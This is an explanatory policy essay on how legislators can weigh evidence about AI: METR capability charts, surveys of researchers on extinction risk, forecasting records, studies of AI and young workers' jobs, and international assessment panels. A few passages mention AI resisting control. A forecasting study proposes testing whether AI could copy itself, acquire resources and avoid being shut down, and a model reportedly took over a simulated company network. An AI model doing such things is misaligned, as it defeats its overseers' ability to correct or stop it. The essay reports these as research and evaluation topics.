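Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data of this kind that benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He also argues that the gap is widening, because at 80% success OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts imply. His first claim is better supported than his second. Agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so their horizon at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. That is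 fast growth, and it doesn't rule out METR's doubling time. But OpenAI collected the data itself, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Its main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), was that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If they are right, most of that extra productivity did not show up in the benchmark scores, perhaps because computing power or slow experiments held the work back. They may also have estimated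 their productivity poorly.

A legislator can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The index is Anthropic's own, so the 1.9 depends partly on how Anthropic chose to calculate it.

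METR set out to help the public and policymakers understand the pace of AI, but its influence on investors and executives is easier to see. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that chief executives have changed strategy because of what METR's chart might imply, and that both optimists and pessimists use it to support their predictions. The clearest government use of the method is AISI's doubling time for hacking tasks, which is at least relevant to a decision a minister has to make. METR's general chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI will replace or how likely it is to escape control.

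### Over half, or 3%

People often use surveys to judge how dangerous AI is. AI Impacts, a research group with a focus on existential risk, surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similar loss of power. A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers that summer. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% of them were most worried about existential risk. Advocates on opposing sides can therefore both truthfully cite surveys to a committee, one to show that most AI researchers see a serious chance of catastrophe and the other to show that hardly any worry about it most.

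The two teams asked different questions. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The UCL team asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Someone could think there is a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction and still name something else as their biggest worry.

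More than 50% of researchers in one survey put the chance of disaster at 10% or higher, and 3.4% in the other name it first. If both groups held the same views, at least 46% would give disaster a chance of 10% or higher without naming it first. Some of them may think the disaster is a long way off. Others may never have considered its probability until they had to give a number in a survey, in which case the number doesn't mean much.

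The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. It put 3.4% under "existential risk", 4.0% under "alignment and control", 2.0% under "advanced AI", 1.6% under "safety" and 1.0% under "disempowerment". Together these come to at most 12%, because one answer could go in up to three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn’t tell the full story" and that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Still, even 12% is a small minority. The largest category, malicious use, had only 10.6%, so researchers didn't agree on any one worry.

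AI Impacts' results depend on wording too. In *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe its 2023 survey, which gave different versions of a question to different researchers. The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or disempowerment, and 10% for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause it. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%. People like round numbers, and those percentages include everyone who answered exactly 10%.

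The wording of the questions changed the same survey's dates even more. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the date became 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating them all would take 69 years longer. An official's idea of how much time she had would depend heavily on which question she read.

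Neither survey's sample could settle what researchers in general think. In 2023, AI Impacts invited people who had published at leading conferences and in journals, and about 15% replied. The UCL team invited 99,516 people who had written papers on a preprint site, including people who only apply AI in other fields. It gives a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 responses it analysed are 4.3% of those invited. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to answer either survey, though it isn't obvious which feelings.

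The UCL team, which includes Jack Stilgoe, argues that policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. The survey alone doesn't support that advice, because a danger doesn't become smaller when people worry more about something else. The team argues more convincingly that researchers shouldn't be asked for probabilities at all, because an average of 1,580 guesses hides how unsure each person was.

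Both surveys took place in 2024, before the incidents and advances of 2026. A new survey could ask the same researchers to give a probability, name their main worry and say how they would divide a government's effort between the risks. The last question is closest to what a legislator has to decide, and neither headline covers it.

### Three groups of forecasters

Forecasters at least have to give answers that someone can score later. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed in the virus laboratory, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and compares their answers with those of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, which it combines and later scores. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee,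 builds models of AI progress and writes scenarios from them.

| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 scenario | AI that outperforms the best human programmers | March 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2047 |
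| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

Much of the disagreement comes from forecasts using different milestones. Metaculus' "weakly general" system has to pass four tests, including playing an old video game. The Forecasting Research Institute asks when AI will beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is far harder. But different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, since Metaculus' "general" system also has to assemble a model car.

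The 2050 date is also easy to misread because the experts gave it on the assumption that the milestone arrives before 2100. Their median chance of that was 80%, so the two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which is too low to say that the experts expect it by then.

Experts have tended to underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict AI's results on several tests, and it checked their forecasts in 2025. On four measures of AI ability, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. The four misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent ones would be,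 because the same improvements in models produced all four results. However, the institute said in 2026 that its newer panel still seemed to be underestimating progress substantially.

People who work on AI risk have also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 12-hour estimate was itself uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the report of a horizon of one working week in November is right, the year will end near or above the top of her range, though METR has changed the tasks since she made the forecast.

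Her colleagues also underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The AI Futures Project made the opposite error. Its scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Scott Alexander, who defends the AI companies' leaders against the charge of hype, co-wrote the scenario. When the project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That is a serious miss for a scenario mainly about speed, though the project deserves credit for publishing the grade.

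Whether the scenario is still too fast depends on how progress is measured. Mowshowitz thinks, based on METR's findings at Anthropic, that AI's contribution to research is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam compares the scenario with the work agents complete at OpenAI and finds it far too fast. Both can be right, since AI may greatly help researchers long before it can do their jobs alone. The scenario's most important predictions are about 2027, so officials will soon have better evidence.

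Metaculus forecasters have mostly moved their date for the first general AI system earlier. In early 2022 they expected it around the middle of the century, and they now expect it in 2032. A good forecast should change with new information, but if it keeps moving in the same direction, forecasters could have predicted the next change and already included it. An official might reasonably guess that the date will move earlier again, but *AI 2027* went wrong by assuming that progress would keep getting faster.

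### From benchmarks to extinction

Forecasting panels have the best available track records on AI, and they are useful for questions like the ones forecasters have already answered. If a panel has repeatedly predicted slower progress on benchmarks than occurred, an official preparing for the next generation of hacking tools should plan for an earlier date than the panel gives.

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-run questions and found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. It also found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy and how much they worried about extinction. Past accuracy therefore gives officials no strong reason to prefer either figure.

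A forecast of extinction has several parts, and short-run questions test only some of them. Suppose an official puts the chance that AI will surpass people at nearly everything by 2050 at 40%, the chance that people then lose control of it at 20%, and the chance that everyone then dies at 10%. Multiplying these gives a 0.8% chance of extinction. If she learns that forecasters have been underestimating AI and raises the first figure to 80%, her answer doubles to 1.6%. A colleague who keeps the first figure at 40% but puts each of the others at 50% gets 10%, and scores on a mathematics benchmark can't settle their disagreement about those two figures.

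The superforecasters' record is also limited here because they earned their reputations mostly on questions about politics and economics that had answers within a year or so. On such questions, forecasters are usually right to assume that things will stay much as they are. That assumption may have misled the superforecasters about AI benchmarks, and it would mislead them badly about an event with no precedent. But it has also kept them from believing many false predictions of doom.

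The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find short-run questions whose answers would change people's minds about the long run. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together a group of sceptics and a group of people worried about AI. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 0.1%, and the worried group's was about 20%. After weeks of discussion, they still disagreed almost as much. The most useful short-run question they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A government could pay evaluators to test for this every year, although the forecasters expected even this answer to close only a small part of the gap.

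## Job losses: forecasts against labour statistics

The US government counts jobs and unemployed people every month, so a warning that AI will put millions out of work should be easier to check than one about extinction. The figures show that employment hadn't collapsed by the summer of 2026, but they are much less clear about whether AI has begun to keep young people out of office jobs. Economists working with millions of records still disagree about that.

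### Two forecasts from 2025

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% in one to five years. Unemployment was a little over 4% at the time. The interview appeared on 28 May 2025, so the forecast period runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Amodei gave no calculation linking AI's capabilities to the number of jobs lost. He suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue to share out the gains, and pointed out that this was against his own interest.

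Anyone can check the unemployment rate, but no official series counts entry-level white-collar jobs. The article also predicted that employers would wait at first and then replace people "almost overnight". If that is right, unemployment could stay low until 2029 and be only weak evidence against the forecast. A legislator who waited for official figures to confirm the forecast would then have little time left to prepare.

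In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) presented this as a rebuttal of Amodei, but McCrory was describing the past and Amodei was predicting the next few years, so both could be right.

The minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, who work under Senator Bernie Sanders, gave a much larger number in *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (October 2025). They warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years.

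The staff took 15,638 tasks from a federal catalogue of occupations and asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, how far machines could do each one within ten years: not at all, with a person's help, partly or fully. They combined the answers into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks double. They then converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied it by the occupation's 2023 employment. The total was 97 million displaced workers, or roughly three jobs in five, including 89% of fast-food and counter workers and 40% of registered nurses.

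The step from tasks to jobs is the weakest. Suppose AI took over paperwork that fills 40% of a nurse's week. A hospital could dismiss 40% of its nurses, or keep them all and treat more patients. The total also leaves out any new jobs that AI creates. And GPT-4.1 has no track record of forecasting employment ten years ahead, so its ratings may largely repeat people's published predictions.

The staff admitted that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called the result one potential future. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) described the analysis as ChatGPT-based, but not in the headline. The report also recommended a tax on robots and a 32-hour working week, so Pielke would call the staff issue advocates. But they explained their method well enough for readers to find fault with it, which Amodei did not do for his number.

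### A 19% gap among young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could do an occupation's tasks. The main exposure ratings came from GPT-4, so this study also starts from a model's estimate of what models can do, but it then compares that estimate with what happened to people's jobs.

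Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This figure measures the gap between the groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, and workers over 30 showed no comparable gap.

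Employers mostly caused the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment fell most in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, but there was no such pattern where they mainly use it for help with their own work. An official would expect this difference if AI were responsible.

Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI did about 18 percentage points worse than in the least exposed fifth, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, and adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to 9 points. When the researchers also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and could have been due to chance. AI may be reducing graduate employment because it is good at what people learn at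 university, in which case adjusting for the share of graduates removes part of AI's real effect. Or something else may have reduced graduate employment, such as the pandemic's disruption of education.

Exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic, and part of their later fall reversed that gain. But by November 2022 they were roughly back to their pre-boom position relative to other jobs, and they have since dropped about 17 points further.

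The headline measure has changed too. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline after adjusting for events at each firm. The researchers now prefer a simpler comparison without that adjustment, which gives 15% for July 2025 and 19% for June 2026. They disclose the switch and report that the firm-adjusted results were sensitive to how they processed the data. A legislator who compares the original 13% with the current 19% would overstate the growth, which was four points rather than six.

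### Remote work as a rival explanation

Software developers and management consultants are highly exposed to AI, and they can also work from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that many studies have confused exposure to AI with suitability for remote work. On the measures they use, the rankings of occupations by these two traits have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

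One study used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. When the analysis included only AI, the junior share of new hires had fallen by about five percentage points by 2025 in occupations with much higher exposure. Analysing only remote work gave about the same result. When the analysis included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

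Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring, because beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues. Both are harder when everyone is at home, so a firm gets less from hiring them. Lambert and Schindler also found that firms and regions that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 went on to hire relatively fewer juniors. That is better evidence than exposure, which only measures what an employer could do.

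Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York linked jobs that can be done remotely to as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic, according to Allwork.Space's *Remote Work May Be To Blame For Gen Z’s Entry-Level Hiring Crisis* (2026). OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the bank's analysis didn't find AI to be the explanation. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026). Google economists blamed interest rates instead, Fortune reported in June 2026. Google sells AI, so it has a reason to prefer that explanation, but the explanation can be tested. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues did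 so using data on how strongly interest rates affect each occupation, their estimate hardly changed.

The payroll study also tested remote work as an explanation, using data from Lambert and Schindler, and the 18-point difference fell only to 15. When the study copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The results probably differ because the two teams have different data. Lambert and Schindler use online career profiles and job advertisements, and judge who is junior from the position and the person's work history, while the payroll study uses workers' ages. Neither study can directly identify which workers lost an opportunity because their employer used AI.

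The timing makes it hard to blame AI alone for the decline in junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. Employ America's *Don’t blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* reports that only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI. By 2026 the share had reached about 22%, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

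These figures count firms, most of which are small, so they don't measure how many people work at firms that use AI. A manager may also report that her firm doesn't use AI while her staff use ChatGPT on their own. Even so, 3.7% of firms is very low if AI was already cutting hiring across the country in 2023.

### One labour market, several answers

| Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls, all ages | Most exposed fifth of occupations, November 2022 to June 2026 | Up about 4%, against 6% for all occupations |
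| ADP payrolls, ages 22 to 25 | Two most exposed fifths against the other three, same period | 19% shortfall |
| ADP payrolls, youngest workers | Most exposed fifth against least exposed, 2022 to 2024 | 13.2 points worse |
| American Community Survey, youngest workers | The same | 2.2 points worse, which could be chance |
| Government employment records, ages 22 to 24 | Most exposed industries and states, ten quarters after ChatGPT | Down 12% |
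| Graduates aged 22 to 27 | Unemployment rate in mid-2026 | A little over 5% |

The first two rows are easy to reconcile. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among those young workers removes at most about 0.6% of all jobs, which growth elsewhere easily offsets. Monthly national totals are therefore a poor way to detect early harm to a small group.

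The third and fourth rows are harder to reconcile because they make the same comparison over the same years. The American Community Survey is a large government survey of households, while ADP's clients are mostly bigger firms. If a large company stops hiring young programmers and a start-up takes them on, the government survey can count both changes, but ADP's panel records the loss and may miss the gain.

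The gap is similar in the two sources for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 points in ADP and 21.3 in the survey. The sources differ mostly in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people did worse in ADP and much better in the survey. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey's answers, and with unweighted counts the overall gap roughly doubles, to 4.7 points. An official could reasonably conclude that the gap is real in white-collar industries and that 19% is too high for the whole economy.

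The fifth row comes from *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on employers' administrative records, which depend less on who answers a survey or buys ADP's services. Tucker found that hiring of people aged 22 to 24 in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. Tucker estimates that higher interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment, but not the rapid drop in hiring. These independent data support the payroll study's general pattern. But hardly any firms reported using AI when the drop began, so it is also consistent with explanations unrelated to AI.

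Unemployment figures leave out a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop, because she has a job. *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026), from the economics blog Conversable Economist, concludes that an unemployment rate just over 5% is no jobs apocalypse, though the gap in unemployment rates between young graduates and graduates of all ages seems to be widening.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less exposed to AI, and takes this as a sign that AI isn't the main cause. This is a fair argument about unemployment in general, but it is weaker against the payroll study, which found a similar gap in occupations where few workers have degrees. Bank tellers and receptionists, for instance, are fairly exposed to AI and can't easily work from home.

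### What an early warning would look like

The gap's growth from 15% to 19% is only weak evidence that AI, rather than remote work, is the cause. A widening gap seems to point to AI because the models keep improving, while most offices settled their remote-work rules some time ago. But even if employers cut entry-level hiring only once, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 could fall for up to four years, as people hired before the cut aged out of the group and too few newcomers replaced them. Further widening in 2027 and 2028 would be harder to explain without a new cause.

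Better evidence would come from comparing employers that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could make only a rough comparison, between states, because their payroll records don't identify firms and so couldn't be matched with data on which firms had adopted AI. Employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and it fell least in the states where they use it least. But those states also differ in other ways.

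If Amodei is right, the effects should also spread from hiring to dismissals, and from people in their early twenties to experienced workers in the same occupations. As of June 2026, the ADP data showed neither change. An official could write down now what evidence would change her mind, such as a rise in dismissals of exposed workers in their thirties that appears in both payroll and government records for two consecutive quarters. Nobody could then adjust the test to fit the results, and she would have an answer well before unemployment reached 10%.

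Sanders's staff proposed requiring companies to report layoffs caused by automation. This would cost little, but employers might blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, or avoid mentioning it. It would also miss the gap researchers have found, because a young person whom nobody hires never appears in a layoff notice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would prefer frequent records on every worker in the country, with ages and occupations. A government could build these records from information employers mostly hold already, and they would be useful whether the cause of the gap is AI, remote work or something else.

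If remote work caused the decline, Lambert and Schindler think better management of beginners could solve much of the problem, while a decline caused by AI might need far more dramatic policies.

### Statistical agencies as intermediaries

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official US unemployment rate, does several things that AI companies don't do when they report on their own models. It announces its release dates long in advance, so it can't hold back a bad number until after an election. It uses the same published methods whichever party the result helps. It also revises its first employment estimates as late replies arrive from employers, and later corrects them against tax records, so anyone can see how wrong the early figures were.

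The bureau is a science arbiter in Pielke's sense. It can tell a legislator how many people have jobs, but its monthly figures don't show why the number changed. Its household survey covers about 60,000 homes, enough to estimate a national rate but too few to track a group as small as 23-year-old accountants. The argument about young workers therefore depends heavily on payroll data from ADP, a private company. ADP lets Stanford publish monthly results by occupation but not the underlying records, and it also supports the Stanford laboratory that produced the study.

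On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported weak hiring in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Hours later President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. The revisions were unusually large, and it is reasonable to ask why. But an honest agency revises its early estimates when it gets better data, and the commissioner doesn't calculate the figures herself.

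The dismissal doesn't show that anyone has altered a number since. Faking the figures would be difficult, because many career staff produce them and outsiders can compare them with state tax records or ADP's data. Subtler damage is more likely. A commissioner whose predecessor was fired over a large revision has a reason to delay the next one, or to drop a new survey question that might produce unwelcome answers. If AI did start to destroy jobs, the bureau would have to report it to a president who wants America to stay ahead in AI.

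McEntarfer later co-wrote a Stanford policy brief on AI and jobs, published in July 2026. She can now say publicly what she thinks is causing the trouble, which heads of statistical agencies normally avoid doing. But she no longer runs the surveys, and some Republicans will probably read anything she writes with her dismissal in mind.

### Trust in federal figures changes sides

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 1,036 American adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026. USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government data, paid for the survey and worked on it. AP-NORC (2026) reported that 44% of adults trusted information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount.

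| At least moderate trust in federal agencies' information | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 26% | 49% |
| Democrats | 72% | 41% |

The survey's margin of error is 4.1 points for the whole sample and larger for each party. The Republicans' eight-point lead in 2026 could therefore be chance, but the swings of 23 and 31 points are too large to be. Trust in federal information about jobs and unemployment also fell. The share of respondents with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in inflation figures fell from 26% to 18%.

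Republican trust in the agencies nearly doubled in two years, while Democratic trust fell sharply. A change in the agencies' reliability can't explain both shifts. The obvious change in that period was that a Republican replaced a Democrat as president. The firing of McEntarfer did give Democrats a specific reason for doubt, though the survey doesn't show how many of them had it in mind. It is harder to find anything in the agencies' methods that would explain the rise in Republican trust.

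Fixed methods and release dates set in advance make a statistic more reliable, but most people never look at them. A legislator who uses the official unemployment rate to argue that AI has or hasn't eliminated jobs is citing some of the best evidence available. Many voters will still decide whether to believe the figure based on who is in the White House, much as the two parties in Congress already rely on different research.

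## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel

People who distrust their own government's figures might believe a group of scientists from many countries. Two such groups now assess AI for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a British summit in 2023. The other is a panel of 40 experts that the United Nations (UN) created in 2025. Both groups review what companies, universities and government institutes have published, without testing models themselves, and tell officials how strong the evidence is.

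### Who writes the Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wanted a shared account of what general-purpose AI could do and what might go wrong. Yoshua Bengio, who had testified alongside Amodei that July, became chair of the resulting International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026.

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, but most only commented on drafts written by a team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel reviewed the combined text. The writers decided which comments to accept. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which could correct mistakes about their own models but could also push for gentler wording. The published report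 doesn't include their comments.

Governments backed the report by nominating people to its advisory panel, and British and Indian ministers wrote forewords. The published panel list names 29 countries, including Britain, China, France, Germany, India and Japan, along with the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The United States isn't on the list. Many of the writers work at American universities, so the report does draw on American expertise, but a US senator who cites it can't say that her own government helped review it.

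Nominating an adviser commits a government to very little. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government, any contributor or Bengio himself. Britain is the most closely involved government. AISI supplied nine of the secretariat's 14 members, and the British government owns the copyright, though Bengio and colleagues say the writers had full discretion over the content.

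The writers can use research that hasn't passed peer review. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) explains that the writers judge a source by its originality, its impact, and how open it is about its methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. A stricter rule would exclude system cards and most tests of recent models. But a company's claim can have a big impact before anyone has checked it. AI has no equivalent of GRADE, the standard system in public health for scoring evidence before officials rely on it, so readers have to trust the writers' judgment.

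The International AI Safety Report records disagreement by setting out more than one possibility. In its account, for instance, AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. This is honest but doesn't help much with planning, so the 2026 edition added scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, whose panels have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks.

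The 2026 edition also covers less than the first. It concentrates on risks from the most capable models and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because the UN's panel would cover such subjects. Critics who think talk of future dangers draws attention away from present ones may dislike this choice, but the report still includes some present harms, one of which is among its best-documented risks.

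### A documented harm and an open question

Bengio and colleagues write that people misuse AI to make non-consensual sexual images and material for scams, fraud and blackmail. They call the occurrence of these harms "well-documented" but say that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, an article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, quotes the report's finding that media-reported incidents have increased substantially since 2021. That count depends on what journalists cover, so it is better evidence that the harm exists than of how fast it is growing.

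The report is less certain about hacking. Security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and government-linked groups use AI in their operations. But according to The Standard, the report finds too little data to establish whether attackers or defenders have benefited more. This is hard to settle because the same model can help both. Claude Mythos Preview later did so within weeks, finding flaws for developers to fix and taking over a simulated company network.

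Officials need more data on both fake sexual images and AI hacking, but they can act sooner on the images. Each fake sexual image harms someone, so a legislator can justify a ban without knowing how many exist. Restricting AI hacking tools might hurt defenders more than attackers, and the report doesn't establish whether it would.

### When to stop waiting for proof

Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which officials who act too soon may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait for firm proof may leave people unprotected. The UN's panel puts more emphasis on the danger of waiting, because the evidence might come too late to use.

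Waiting is attractive only if it produces better evidence before the harm arrives. Suppose a study will show within a year whether a threat is real. Let p be the chance that it is real, and q the chance that a real threat does its damage before the study is finished. As before, F is the cost of acting against an unreal threat, and M is the harm that acting in time would prevent. Acting now has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Waiting has an expected cost of p × q × M. Acting now is therefore better when

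p > F ÷ (F + q × M)

If M is nine times F and the damage is sure to come before the study, officials should act when the threat is more than 10% likely to be real. If the chance that the damage comes first is only 20%, the threshold rises to about 36%, so an official who thinks the threat is 25% likely to be real should wait for the study.

If nobody is running a study, she gains nothing by waiting, and the threshold goes back to 10%. People who argue for waiting often make the mistake of asking for more evidence without paying anyone to collect it.

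The warning about entrenching bad rules concerns F. If a mistaken law does twice as much harm because nobody can repeal it, the 36% rises to about 53%. Legislators can make early action safer by writing laws that expire unless renewed.

### How the UN chose its panel

The UN group's full name is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires it to summarise existing research in a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and lets it write shorter briefs when it sees fit. The panel can't cover military uses of AI. The General Assembly adopted these terms without a vote on 26 August 2025.

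More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places, according to the Inquirer. Three UN bodies reviewed them, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a list, and the General Assembly appointed the members to three-year terms in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source.

No more than two members of the panel can share a nationality or an employer. American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, by the panel's own count (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), but Americans and Chinese hold only four of its 40 seats. Countries that buy AI from elsewhere are more likely to see such a panel as fair, though it may know less about the newest models. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the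 Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility.

Candidates for the UN panel had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. An interest doesn't disqualify anyone, and one member, Joëlle Barral of France, is an executive at Google DeepMind. Someone like her may understand frontier models better than most academics, but readers should know what she stands to gain. The rules require donations to the panel to be made public, but they don't require the same of members' disclosures.

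Ukraine saw a possible conflict of interest in a panel member whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The American delegate said that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" and objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel. The concern about ceding authority is misplaced, because the panel has no authority over anyone. The objection to the selection process is fairer, since UN bodies reviewed the candidates and the UN Secretary-General proposed the members.

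President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. That month he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. His government therefore accepts some international discussion of AI's risks, but his speech will make it harder for American officials to cite the UN's panel.

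### The panel's first report

The panel held its first meeting in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Over about three months, its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report represents a "broad consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point", so a reader can't tell which findings Bengio or Barral doubts.

The most useful part may be the list of questions that the panel can't yet answer confidently. These include how AI affects employment, how much it helps people make biological weapons, and whether existing rules on AI work. The panel also warns that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

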